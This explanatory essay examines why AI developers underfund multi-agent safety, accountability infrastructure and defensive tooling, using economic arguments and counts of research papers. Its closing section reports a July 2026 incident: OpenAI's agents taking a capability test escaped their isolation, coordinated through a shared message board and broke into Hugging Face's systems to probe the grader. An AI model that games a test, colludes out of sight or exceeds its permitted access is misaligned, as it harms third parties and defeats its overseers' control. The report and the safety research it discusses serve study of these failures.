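# Why frontier AI developers underinvest in multi-agent safety and defensive public goods, and who else could supply them

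## What is said to be missing, and why a company might not pay for it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They all publish safety research, most of it on single-model alignment, which means getting one AI model to do what its developer or user intends. Critics say this leaves other kinds of safety work underfunded. They argue that companies pay for work that earns them something, and that some safety work earns its funder very little even when it is worth a great deal to society as a whole. If the critics are right, better intentions inside the companies would not fix the shortage, and a government, a philanthropist or a public safety institute would have to pay. Otherwise, outside funders risk paying for research that the companies would have done anyway.

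Three kinds of work are said to be missing. Multi-agent safety research tries to understand and reduce the risks that arise when AI systems interact. It deals mostly with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for someone, such as placing orders or writing and running code. For example, researchers might simulate a market in which some firms' buying agents haggle with other firms' selling agents, and watch whether the sellers settle on a high price. Accountability infrastructure consists of the identifiers, logs, incident reports, audits and standards that let others find out who did what and hold them responsible. If an agent had to show a registered number before placing an order, for instance, a shop with ten thousand fake orders could find the person behind them. Defensive tooling protects society from misuse or accidents, whichever AI system causes them. One example is a fix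 for a flaw in a free software library that thousands of websites run.

How much these things matter depends on how widely powerful AI spreads. If two or three careful companies held all the powerful models and kept them under close control, aligning those models well would remove much of the danger, and the rest would be a useful supplement. But if dozens of companies, governments and private users run powerful models, and some of them are careless or hostile, one developer's precautions don't make another developer's model safe. Safety then depends on how the systems interact, whether anyone can trace the damage, and whether defenders fix weak points before attackers find them. Someone who expects a few companies to keep control of powerful AI, and defenders to stay ahead of attackers without special effort, can reasonably rank all three lower.

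### How agents fail together

Multi-agent safety is the least familiar of the three. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard catalogue of failures, sorted by what the agents want and whether society wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share an objective but fail to reach it. Conflict happens when agents with different but overlapping goals end up with one outcome although another would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. This broad definition covers overfishing as well as lawsuits and wars. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as sellers in a market should.

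To illustrate miscoordination, the same researchers gave extra training to two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. One copy learned American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Another model described pictures of road scenes to both. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The experimenters had taught the two drivers opposite habits, so the result was largely built in, and forty simulations can't show how often such failures would happen on real roads. But the experiment does illustrate how testing models separately can miss a problem, since each driver can follow its own rules correctly and give an examiner no reason to worry. Hammond and colleagues complained in 2025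 that developers were testing their systems in this isolated way.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and whether a group of agents has one principal or several also bears directly on money. A single-principal group works for one party, as when a software firm sets twenty agents to work on its own code, while a multi-principal group works for several parties with different interests. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a mid-2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, described most present-day cases as single-principal, with multi-principal ones beginning to emerge.

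When one customer's agents fail to coordinate, the customer loses time and complains to the vendor, so the vendor has a reason to fix the fault. Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because these problems stem from the agents' goals and greater capability may make them worse. Aligning each agent more closely with its principal does not help if the principals disagree. The incentive to fix collusion is especially weak. If two sellers' pricing agents keep prices high, both sellers profit at their customers' expense, so neither will ask the developer to fix the problem.

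The economic argument therefore predicts little work on conflict and collusion between different owners' agents, which is only part of what the phrase "multi-agent safety" suggests. Company spending on teamwork among one customer's agents is consistent with the argument.

### Public goods, club goods and externalities

Paul Samuelson gave economists their modern account of public goods in 1954. He defined them as goods for which one person's use "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Economists now call this property non-rivalry. Five years later Richard Musgrave proposed another criterion, non-excludability, which means that nobody can keep others from benefiting. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by it. "Public good" now means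 something with both properties, and national defence is the usual example. A club good is non-rival, but outsiders can be kept out, as they can at a cinema. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. Pollution is the standard example of a negative externality, and every public good creates positive ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the resulting problem with a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. It is worth 200 to them together, so it is worth building, and if they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But if Sally pays for the whole station, Bob comes out 100 ahead by paying nothing. If Sally pays nothing, Bob would lose 50 by paying for it alone, so he again does better by not paying. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station isn't built, even though both want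 it.

This problem is severe in research. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that free enterprise will underinvest in research for three reasons. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against failure without weakening the incentive to succeed. The researcher can capture only part of the value. And knowledge costs almost nothing to reuse, so any price on it excludes some people who would have benefited. Arrow illustrated the second reason with a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance benefits from the discovery, as does the next inventor who studies related metals, but no practical patent system could charge them all. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results serve mainly as raw material for further research. Much of the work on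 how agents interact is still basic research.

Richard Nelson had reached a similar conclusion in a 1959 paper. Looking back on both papers in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he recalled trying to explain why some big firms run basic research programmes, but still concluding that government must carry most of the cost.

A company can sometimes get round the difficulty by excluding people who don't pay, but much depends on how people supply the safety work. A repair to free software is about as public as a good can be. Findings from a multi-agent testbed are a public good if the researchers publish them, and a club good if five companies share them under a confidentiality agreement. An agent registry can turn non-members away, although a shop that never joined still gains when fraudsters give up. In *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related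 research*, Garber and Romer write that governments have two basic tools for underfunded research: direct subsidies and stronger property rights. Property rights make exclusion easier, but they are a poor tool for safety. Arrow had already pointed out that the better a firm keeps the value of its knowledge to itself, the less others use that knowledge. For an ordinary invention this means some lost output, but for a defence it means that people who did not pay stay exposed, and an attacker can start with them.

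This is why the discussion soon turns to outside funders. Arrow concluded that government, "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", would have to finance research, and he thought institutes with money from industry, government and philanthropy could do more. He acknowledged that such a funder has no market price to guide how much it spends and has to find some other way of keeping the recipients efficient.

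### Four reasons for a low return

The private return on an investment is what it earns the investor, and the social return is what it earns everyone together. The textbook reason the two differ is that rivals free-ride. If one developer works out how to stop agents from colluding and publishes the method, its competitors can adopt it the same week. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes how such spillovers from research in general raise the social rate of return without changing the private rate.

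A developer that expects no blame for a harm gains little by preventing it, even if rivals could copy none of its work. Blame depends on attribution, or tracing a harm to the party responsible. If a chatbot insults a customer, its developer is easy to identify, and the developer's reputation suffers. But if agents from four companies together crash a market, it may be impossible to tell whose agent was at fault, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out in its analysis of company incentives.

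Safety work can also hurt the company that pays for it. Research that demonstrates a danger gives regulators a reason to act, and it gives an injured person's lawyer proof that the company knew. Delaney and colleagues raise both worries about experiments with deliberately deceptive models. The same worries apply to incident reports and agent logs, which somebody can later use against the company that kept them. But good records can sometimes help a company clear itself, and an insurer or a large customer may insist on them.

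Studying how two companies' agents behave together requires access to both, but the companies may fear antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, or may not want to reveal trade secrets to each other. Competition authorities allow some cooperation that serves the public, such as setting technical standards, so antitrust law seems to make this work harder rather than prohibit it.

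These four reasons call for different remedies. Free-riding and untraceable harm reduce what a company earns from the work, while exposure and legal obstacles increase what it spends. A grant can pay for a testbed that also benefits rivals, but it does not make a company willing to hand over embarrassing logs. Legal protection for honest reporting might do more than money to encourage that disclosure.

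### A worked example

All the figures that follow are invented. They illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of any real programme.

Five developers of equal size are each considering a multi-agent testbed that costs $10 million. It would prevent $100 million of harm, of which $40 million would fall on the developers and $60 million on everyone else. Each developer would save a fifth of the $40 million, or $8 million. A developer that funded the testbed would spend $10 million to save $8 million, so none funds it, and society forgoes a net benefit of $90 million.

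Each developer is also considering refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. This too costs $10 million. It prevents only $30 million of harm, but $25 million of that would be the developer's own loss, from lawsuits and departing customers. The developer funds it and comes out $15 million ahead, even though other people get $5 million of benefit for free. Kiesling (2006), an economist, makes this point against colleagues who assume that anything with free-riders must be undersupplied. Kiesling argues that if the payer's own gain exceeds the cost, the payer goes ahead, and "if others derive benefit and free ride on you, so what?"

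Refusal training gets funded even though its social benefit is smaller than the testbed's, because the company paying for it keeps 83% of the benefit, compared with 8% for the testbed. *Why the Private Sector Under Invests in Innovation*, a textbook chapter, puts the original inventor's share at one-third to one-half of an innovation's total economic benefit. Companies innovate a good deal on that share, so losing some of the benefit to others stops investment only when the loss is large relative to the margin between benefit and cost.

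The testbed decision is sensitive to the number of developers and to the law. Let *n* be the number of equal developers and *λ* the fraction of outsiders' losses that the developers must make good. In millions of dollars, one developer's gain from the testbed is then

(40 + 60*λ*) / *n*,

and it pays alone if this exceeds 10.

| Invented case | One developer's gain | Its cost | Does it pay alone? |
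|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | $25M | $10M | Yes |
| Testbed, five developers, no liability to outsiders | $8M | $10M | No |
| Testbed, two developers, no liability to outsiders | $20M | $10M | Yes |
| Testbed, five developers, full liability | $20M | $10M | Yes |
| Testbed, five developers, full liability on paper, but courts trace one-tenth of the harm | $9.2M | $10M | No |

With two developers, each bears half of the industry's losses and has enough reason to build the testbed alone. In this respect, having fewer companies improves provision. In reality the companies are unequal, and under these figures any developer that bore more than a quarter of the industry's losses would pay even if it had many competitors. Two developers may still fail to build the testbed, because each would gain $20 million if the other paid but would net only $10 million by paying itself. If they cannot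 observe each other and both choose at random in the way game theory recommends, each pays half the time, and a quarter of the time nobody builds the testbed. A developer would also decline to pay if it expected the findings to cost it another $12 million in lawsuits, because its total cost would then be $22 million, more than the $20 million it would gain.

Liability makes developers bear losses that would otherwise fall on outsiders. It need not cover all of the outside harm, and with five developers, a little over one-sixth is enough to change their decision. But it has to be enforceable, and the last row of the table shows that even a strict law fails when nobody can establish whose agent did the damage. Accountability infrastructure is therefore valuable beyond its direct use, because without it liability cannot give developers a reason to pay for anything else.

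The critics' argument has a weak point here, because the example shows that no single company would pay but doesn't show that the industry cannot. Two of the five developers could split the bill, spending $5 million each and gaining $8 million each. But every developer would rather be one of the three who get the benefit free, and a pair would have only $6 million of joint surplus to cover legal costs and risks. If all five joined, the surplus would be $30 million, and they might well form a club.

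A club of companies would still count only the $40 million benefit to the industry itself. If the testbed cost $50 million, society as a whole should still build it, but even a perfectly united industry would refuse. Better coordination between companies would fix the shortage at $10 million, but at $50 million only liability, regulation or outside funding would.

### Specialisation, and how to tell

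Another explanation is that companies may be doing the work only they can do and leaving the rest to others. Only OpenAI can retrain its closed models to refuse dangerous requests, but a university group can use small or public models to study bargaining between agents, and a security charity can repair free software. If so, a company's low budget for multi-agent research is no cause for alarm.

Nelson, whose early paper did much to establish the underfunding argument, later came to think it distorting to treat universities and public laboratories as patches for "market failures". He wrote that it is at best incomplete to explain their role only by saying that markets do badly here. One also has to look at what each institution is good at, and universities have long been good at open publication, which is how a public good ought to reach the public. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* fits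 this picture to some extent, since a non-profit organised and published it. Several contributors worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, so those companies are not simply ignoring the subject.

A third explanation, besides free-riding and specialisation, is timing. Hammond and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to the fact that groups of advanced agents were still rare or tightly controlled, while single agents already posed many unsolved problems. If timing is the main cause, company spending should rise without outside help as large numbers of agents with different owners begin to interact.

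A count of company papers cannot decide between these explanations, because all of them predict few papers on multi-agent safety. Total funding from all sources is better evidence. If companies are leaving the work to others through specialisation, universities, governments or charities should be funding it at something like its value. If they are staying away too, there is a gap rather than a division of labour. The work's value is hard to measure, however, and people who disagree about the size of the risk will disagree about whether the total is adequate.

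One could also watch how companies respond when their private return changes. If a court made developers liable for harm between agents, or a registry made such harm traceable, and company spending then rose sharply, that would point to incentives, since neither event changes what the companies are good at. If spending stayed the same, that would favour specialisation, provided the new liability was large enough for companies to notice.

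The best evidence for deciding between specialisation and incentives probably comes from work that only the companies can do. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models from two rivals against each other unless both consent, and they cannot publish a developer's internal record of incidents. If specialisation is the main explanation, companies should do this work first because they have the advantage in it, whereas if incentives are, companies should put it off because it helps rivals, exposes them to blame and raises legal objections. If companies neglect this work while spending freely on other safety research that outsiders could do equally well, specialisation is hard to defend as the main explanation.

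Both can be true, but a funder needs to know whether a particular problem is likely to be solved commercially. In their 2026 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners asked applicants whether there is "a clear market, coordination, or incentive failure" that makes a commercial solution unlikely. They expected market forces to solve some multi-agent problems but not others. That seems the right starting assumption, and it means applicants have to show for each project why the market is unlikely to solve the problem.

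## A 2020 forecast of what industry would neglect, and the paper counts that test it

In November 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published a forecast of what industry would neglect, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020). He scored ten areas of AI research out of 10 for how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. He calls the scores "entirely subjective". He formed most of the views in the post while writing *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES, with David Krueger. ARCHES proposed, among other things, to keep putting the leading AI systems of the day into social dilemmas, where each party's best move is bad for the group, and to classify the behaviour that emerges. About half of Critch's reason for writing the 2020 post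 was a worry that alignment research concentrated on one person and one AI system, and that success there would not be enough to prevent an extinction-scale catastrophe.

Critch's argument starts from what companies can sell. A company can't roll out a product that breaks whenever conditions change, so it will pay for robustness research, which aims to keep AI systems working in unfamiliar situations. Advertisers have always wanted to know what people like, so preference learning, which teaches a system what people want, has not been neglected. Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, was still fairly neglected in 2020, but he expected companies to take it up because developers who understand their systems can improve them faster.

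The law also puts pressure on companies, but unevenly. Critch observes that under most legal systems, a harm is easier to define and punish when it has a responsible party. Suppose one company's delivery robots keep knocking over cyclists. The cyclists know whom to sue, so the company will fix the robots before it sells more. But if robots from six companies jam a street and block an ambulance, each company can blame the other five. Critch expected companies to make their products safe enough to be legal, which would protect the cyclists, but he expected problems like the jammed street to follow very quickly. He attributes this to how the agents interact rather than to a quirk of the courts. Two imperfectly aligned agents, he argues, make each other's surroundings more complicated, which leaves less capacity for considering bystanders.

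The scores for seven of the ten areas show how this reasoning plays out.

| Research area | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 | Critch's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 0 | Advertisers and product makers need it |
| Robustness | 3 | 1 | Companies can't deploy unreliable products |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 4 | 0 | It provides good training material for AI |
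| Interpretability | 6 | 2 | It speeds up product development |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 5 | 4 | Pressure on companies will grow, but so will the need |
| Minimising side effects | 5 | 4 | The law pays too little attention to harms with several causes |
| Accountability | 7 | 5 | The technical field is very small |

The zero for multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several interacting systems by trial and reward, is easy to misread. Critch expected this research to flourish because agents that practise together keep setting each other new problems, but he did not expect it to become "civic-minded". He thought its most likely use was to help companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, and he gave it only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, against 8 for accountability. He therefore predicted plenty of multi-agent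 research but little work on multi-agent safety, a difference that a simple count of papers on multi-agent systems would not show.

Critch's reasons are easier to test than his scores, which no paper count can directly confirm or refute because he was not always scoring the size of a field. For human-robot interaction, he says he scored the field relative to how large he would like it to be, and he offers lower numbers to readers who care only about size.

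Critch's remedy was to do the research before legislators need it. Legislators are reluctant to require what looks technically impossible, and a company can plausibly call a requirement impossible if the methods for meeting it would take another ten years of research. That is harder to claim once someone has published the methods. Research funded by outsiders could therefore be useful even if no company wanted the results, because it would make a future rule credible.

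One reader, Daniel Filan, objected that the post treats demands for accountability as good by default, when established companies often capture their regulators and get rules that are lenient on them and strict on newcomers. Critch agreed that researchers should serve only the legitimate demands. Another reader, Rohin Shah, argued that preference learning and robustness are among the best tools for meeting public demands. Rules usually require some fuzzy property, such as fairness, so developers need to train the system towards it and make sure it holds in new situations. If Shah is right, research that companies fund for commercial reasons has more public value than Critch allows.

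### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, lead author of a 2017 paper on training AI from human preferences, argued in the comments below the post that societies already have ways of dealing with many parties who want different things. If developers can get an AI system to do what one person wants, he wrote, the same techniques could make a system work for an organisation, so people could go on forming firms and governments that use AI. Systems that each represent one person could also deal with each other in markets or democracies. Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain, but he wanted to know which of them technical research could reduce. He favoured improving institutions, which he thought would mostly not look like AI research, and making AI better at tasks that help to guide society. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people for either job.

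Critch answered that increasing everyone's individual agency doesn't automatically make society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome. He thinks making each system still more loyal to its user would not help. He wants systems that fit into society, meaning that outsiders can see how they work and tell that they are beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he expects political instability and competitive pressure as people fight over what the systems are doing. He thought an existential failure was most likely to come from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

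Christiano's question is a good one, and Critch answers with a list of properties a system should have but says little about the research that would produce them. Critch's earlier point about the law is probably a stronger reply. Christiano relies on existing institutions, and if courts are weakest where several parties share the blame, those institutions would handle multi-agent harms poorly. But this is a better argument for accountability infrastructure than for research on how agents behave. Even a funder who sides with Christiano would have a reason to pay for identifiers and logs.

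Another commenter, Sammy Martin, thought it was too early to assume that ordinary good government would be enough, because experiments with current agents in social dilemmas might reveal a damaging form of coordination that a specific new regulation could prevent. Christiano accepted that it was too early to rule this out.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether the safety work that companies do pay for makes anyone safer. Critch's view was roughly that companies release a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. If a company will release a delivery robot once it fails less than once in ten thousand trips, better robustness research might let the company release it two years sooner, but the robot would be no more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, and will accept a somewhat slower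 product for more reliability if reliability becomes easier to achieve. Christiano's account seems closer to how firms usually design products, while Critch's fits cases where a regulator or an insurer sets a minimum standard. If Critch is right about a large part of the market, anyone who judges by companies' safety budgets will overestimate how much safety the public gets.

### Eighty papers from three companies

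This exchange rested on judgement. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, provided figures by counting the papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published from January 2022 to July 2024. Of the 80 papers they found, 31 dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training and 19 with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can understand. Another 10 covered robustness, 9 covered safety evaluations, and the remaining 11 were spread across five smaller topics. None dealt with multi-agent safety or with the control of untrusted models, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it has goals its developer does not want.

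The top of this list fits Critch's commercial argument fairly well. Training with human feedback grew out of preference learning, and it makes a chatbot much more helpful as well as less offensive. Interpretability is a less certain example, because most of the papers on it came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain them better than any incentive common to the industry.

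The researchers counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation. The paper also had to be relevant to building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. The researchers checked the websites by hand, ran an automated search of a preprint server for safety-related words in titles, and assigned each paper to the one category that fit it best.

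These rules are a large part of why the count was zero. DeepMind had already published Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations that test whether agents cooperate, among other tendencies. Delaney and colleagues knew of it, but some of this work had a first author from outside the company, some wasn't linked from the company's website, and a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" contains no safety keyword. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and senior figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Delaney and colleagues write that the zero underrepresents companies' work. The count does suggest that companies rarely presented such work as safety research, which is a weaker finding than that they neglected it.

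Delaney and colleagues' definition of safe development also excluded most work on accountability infrastructure and defensive tooling, two of the three kinds of work that critics say are missing. It left out technical governance tools and systemic safety work, such as using AI to strengthen cyber defences, so papers on agent identifiers or software repair would not have added to the total. The count is therefore evidence about multi-agent safety, but provides almost none about the other two.

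The figures above come from the corrected version of 25 September 2024, because errors in the team's code had dropped some relevant papers from an earlier version. Some errors may remain. In an online discussion of the work by Delaney and colleagues, a reader who knew the interpretability literature said that a file of their results lacked about half of Google DeepMind's papers on the subject and mislabeled two others. One of the team replied that a language model had assigned the labels in that file and that the researchers had since reviewed them. If the final data also lacked those papers, interpretability's share should be higher than 24%. The total is only 80 papers, so adding a dozen would change the percentages noticeably.

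Since companies don't publish everything, the team also asked what a company gains from each topic. They considered its reputation with customers and recruits, the regulation it faces or expects, and whether the research makes its products more useful. Training with human feedback helps with all three. It prevents embarrassing answers, helps a chatbot avoid output that the law may prohibit, and produces results that customers prefer.

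Companies have weaker incentives to work on multi-agent safety. Harm that can't be traced to a company does less damage to its reputation. Delaney and colleagues add that unclear responsibility makes it hard for a regulator to write an effective rule, so companies have little regulation to prepare for. Companies do benefit from building agents that interact and cooperate well, because those agents are worth more to the people who deploy them, but that gives companies no reason to study collusion.

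Delaney and colleagues left the values of the companies' leaders and staff out of their analysis. All three companies named reducing large-scale risks as one of their founding motives, and the researchers recognised that this might lead to more safety research than incentives alone would. They excluded values because it is unclear how these affect the choice of topics, and because companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes rise.

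### How the predictions have fared

Delaney and colleagues predicted that three thinly covered topics would not become much more attractive to companies: multi-agent safety, safety by design (building AI on different and inherently safer principles) and model organisms of misalignment. Model organisms are AI models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly, for example to deceive, so that they can study the behaviour and test remedies. Delaney and colleagues expected company work on control to grow if outsiders showed that it was promising, since they saw no particular reason for companies to avoid it. Control and multi-agent safety both had zero papers but got different forecasts, because the forecasts rest on the analysis of incentives and the paper count adds little to them.

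The forecast for model organisms now looks too pessimistic. The team had argued that such research could alarm the public and invite regulation and lawsuits, although they allowed that Anthropic, which pioneered it, might continue anyway. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. OpenAI's work is stronger evidence against the forecast, which made no exception for OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, OpenAI researchers trained models on bad advice in narrow areas and studied how the misbehaviour spread to unrelated questions. A handful of papers can't show what share of research such work now has, but these concerns evidently did not stop it.

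This weakens the forecast for multi-agent safety somewhat, because the same method produced both. Perhaps the values that the analysis ignored matter more than it assumed. Or the work may have commercial uses that it missed, since a company that sells autonomous agents needs to know whether its tests would catch a deceptive one. Neither explanation applies much to harm between different companies' agents, because a deceptive model is one developer's problem and that developer can study it alone.

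Delaney and colleagues hedged their forecast on multi-agent safety. They expected the subject to become more relevant as companies built more autonomous agents, but thought unclear attribution would remain a barrier. Some recent work fits that forecast. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), which the Anthropic Fellows Program supported, reports that safety training that works on a single Claude model does not automatically carry over to a team of the same models, apparently in part because responsibility is spread across the team. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving the team a shared safety document restored the single model's behaviour. One developer can find and fix this multi-agent problem within its own products, and the fix improves those products.

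A low count of company papers on a subject does not establish a shortage of research. Companies had published two papers on safety by design, but Delaney and colleagues noted that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, was putting £59 million into one branch of it. They warned that their report could not identify good funding opportunities on its own, because it did not ask how promising each line of research was, whether it might do harm, or who was best placed to pursue it. In a follow-up article, *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest called on governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps.

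### Companies compared with universities

Counts of company papers are more informative when compared with counts from researchers who have different incentives. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers found candidates with a keyword search, then used an OpenAI language model to check whether each was about safety and sort it into one of eight categories. For most of the analysis, they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

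By this measure, about 16% of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. This counts against the claim that companies neglect safety research in general. But companies leave much of their work on making models more capable unpublished, which raises the safety share of what they do publish. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how they divide their staff or budgets.

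Company safety research concentrated increasingly on alignment and model testing, and most of the testing was done before release. Companies focused less on bias, and Strauss and colleagues say that only academics now do ethics and bias research. Taken alone, this could be a sensible division of labour, since a university group can measure bias in a model without owning it.

Strauss and colleagues had a separate category for the safety of agents, covering both single autonomous agents and groups, and described company research in it as "notably absent". This is somewhat better evidence of a gap than Delaney and colleagues' count of zero, because the category is broader and a paper could count without a company researcher as first author. The two counts are not independent, though, because Strauss and colleagues reused the earlier team's data from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. For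 the other companies, they kept only papers whose title or abstract contained terms such as "language model" or "transformer", so research like Melting Pot, on agents in simulated games, could easily have been left out again.

Searching titles and abstracts for particular risks tests the incentive argument more directly. Strauss and colleagues report the number of papers on each risk. The companies published 1,527 papers in total and the universities 3,578, so dividing each group's counts by its total gives comparable rates.

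| Subject of the search | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, factual errors and coding errors | 24 | 15.7 | 28 | 7.8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 5.2 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 6 | 3.9 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Audits, disclosure and standards | 7 | 4.6 | 15 | 4.2 |

Companies published on errors at twice the universities' rate and on misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate, as the incentive argument predicts. A customer who gets a wrong answer may cancel a subscription, but misinformation mostly harms people who never bought the product. Specialisation could also produce some of this pattern, because universities employ many social scientists who study propaganda and fraud, while companies have more engineers who work on accuracy.

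The row on audits, disclosure and standards fits the critics' case less well. It is the closest category in these data to accountability infrastructure, and companies and universities published on it at practically the same low rate. If the pattern is real, universities aren't filling the gap that companies leave, and company incentives can't be the whole explanation, since researchers who don't face them neglect the subject just as much. But the row contains only 22 papers, and a few more on either side would change the comparison.

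Paper counts also depend on which venues they cover. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, the two big machine-learning conferences, concern privacy. Machine-learning conferences rarely publish work on governance, participation and accountability, which get much more room at FAccT and AIES, two smaller conferences devoted to ethics and accountability. A count built around technical papers on language models will find little accountability research partly because the people who do it publish elsewhere.

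Strauss and colleagues blame the pattern on commercial incentives and on what they call "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with unlikely but catastrophic failures of the model itself. If researchers at a company work on alignment because they fear extinction, they may carry on when the company's legal or commercial position changes, and liability for harm between agents would shift their research less than economists might hope. The charge of ideology also depends on a disputed view of the risks, since someone who thinks catastrophe fairly likely would regard the same concentration on alignment as good judgement.

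### What the counts miss

Company figures in these studies stop in March 2025, and *Whose Safety?* has 2025 data only for the field as a whole. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of safety papers on interpretability and understanding models fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. The combined share for robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they decide, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The paper links the shift to large language models, since red-teaming and safeguards grew as companies deployed chatbots. It cautions that shares are unstable for years with fewer than 50 papers.

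Critch expected agent foundations to remain the most neglected of his ten areas, with its score falling only from 8 to 7, and that has been correct so far. The growth of robustness and related work also fits his view that deployment drives research. The evidence on interpretability is less clear, because its share of papers has fallen although he expected its neglect to drop from 6 to 2. A smaller share of a much larger field can still mean more papers, and his forecast runs to 2030.

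Published papers have also become a worse guide to company research. Strauss and colleagues found some decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Companies keep some safety work secret for a better reason, since a paper on how a model resists attack can help attackers. Other work is public but easy to overlook. Anthropic now puts many alignment posts on a separate website, so a count that covered only its main research page would miss them.

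Counting citations doesn't solve these problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities, which suggests that company papers are influential. However, Strauss and colleagues' data appear to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's total across all generative AI research was only 17,709. Adding that one paper could raise the total by almost three-quarters, so the exact totals are not very reliable.

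A large number of papers doesn't prove that a subject is being handled well, either. Safety evaluations were among the better-covered topics in 2024, yet Delaney and colleagues wanted governments and philanthropists to fund work on them, because a company has an incentive to design tests that its own models will pass. They thought paying outside firms to write the tests would only partly help, since those firms would know that easier tests might win them more business.

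The most informative research on harm from deployed systems needs records that only companies hold, such as system logs and internal incident reports. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have the least incentive to study such harm in public, because the same records can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. They propose giving verified academics limited samples, letting accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and allowing regulators to demand the rest. They also think companies would need some legal protection before taking part.

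## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone, but hundreds of them carried out the attack together. OpenAI then had to explain publicly what its tests had missed and what it would now fund. Counting the papers that companies publish doesn't provide this information.

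### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards it applies to its products. It also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the test included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck kept looking for another way to pass, and one of them left a request for help where other agents could read it. Others replied, and the agents came to use the place as a message board. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

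Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands OpenAI had launched (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model.

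The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems looking for clues about the automatic grader that would help them pass. Most already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

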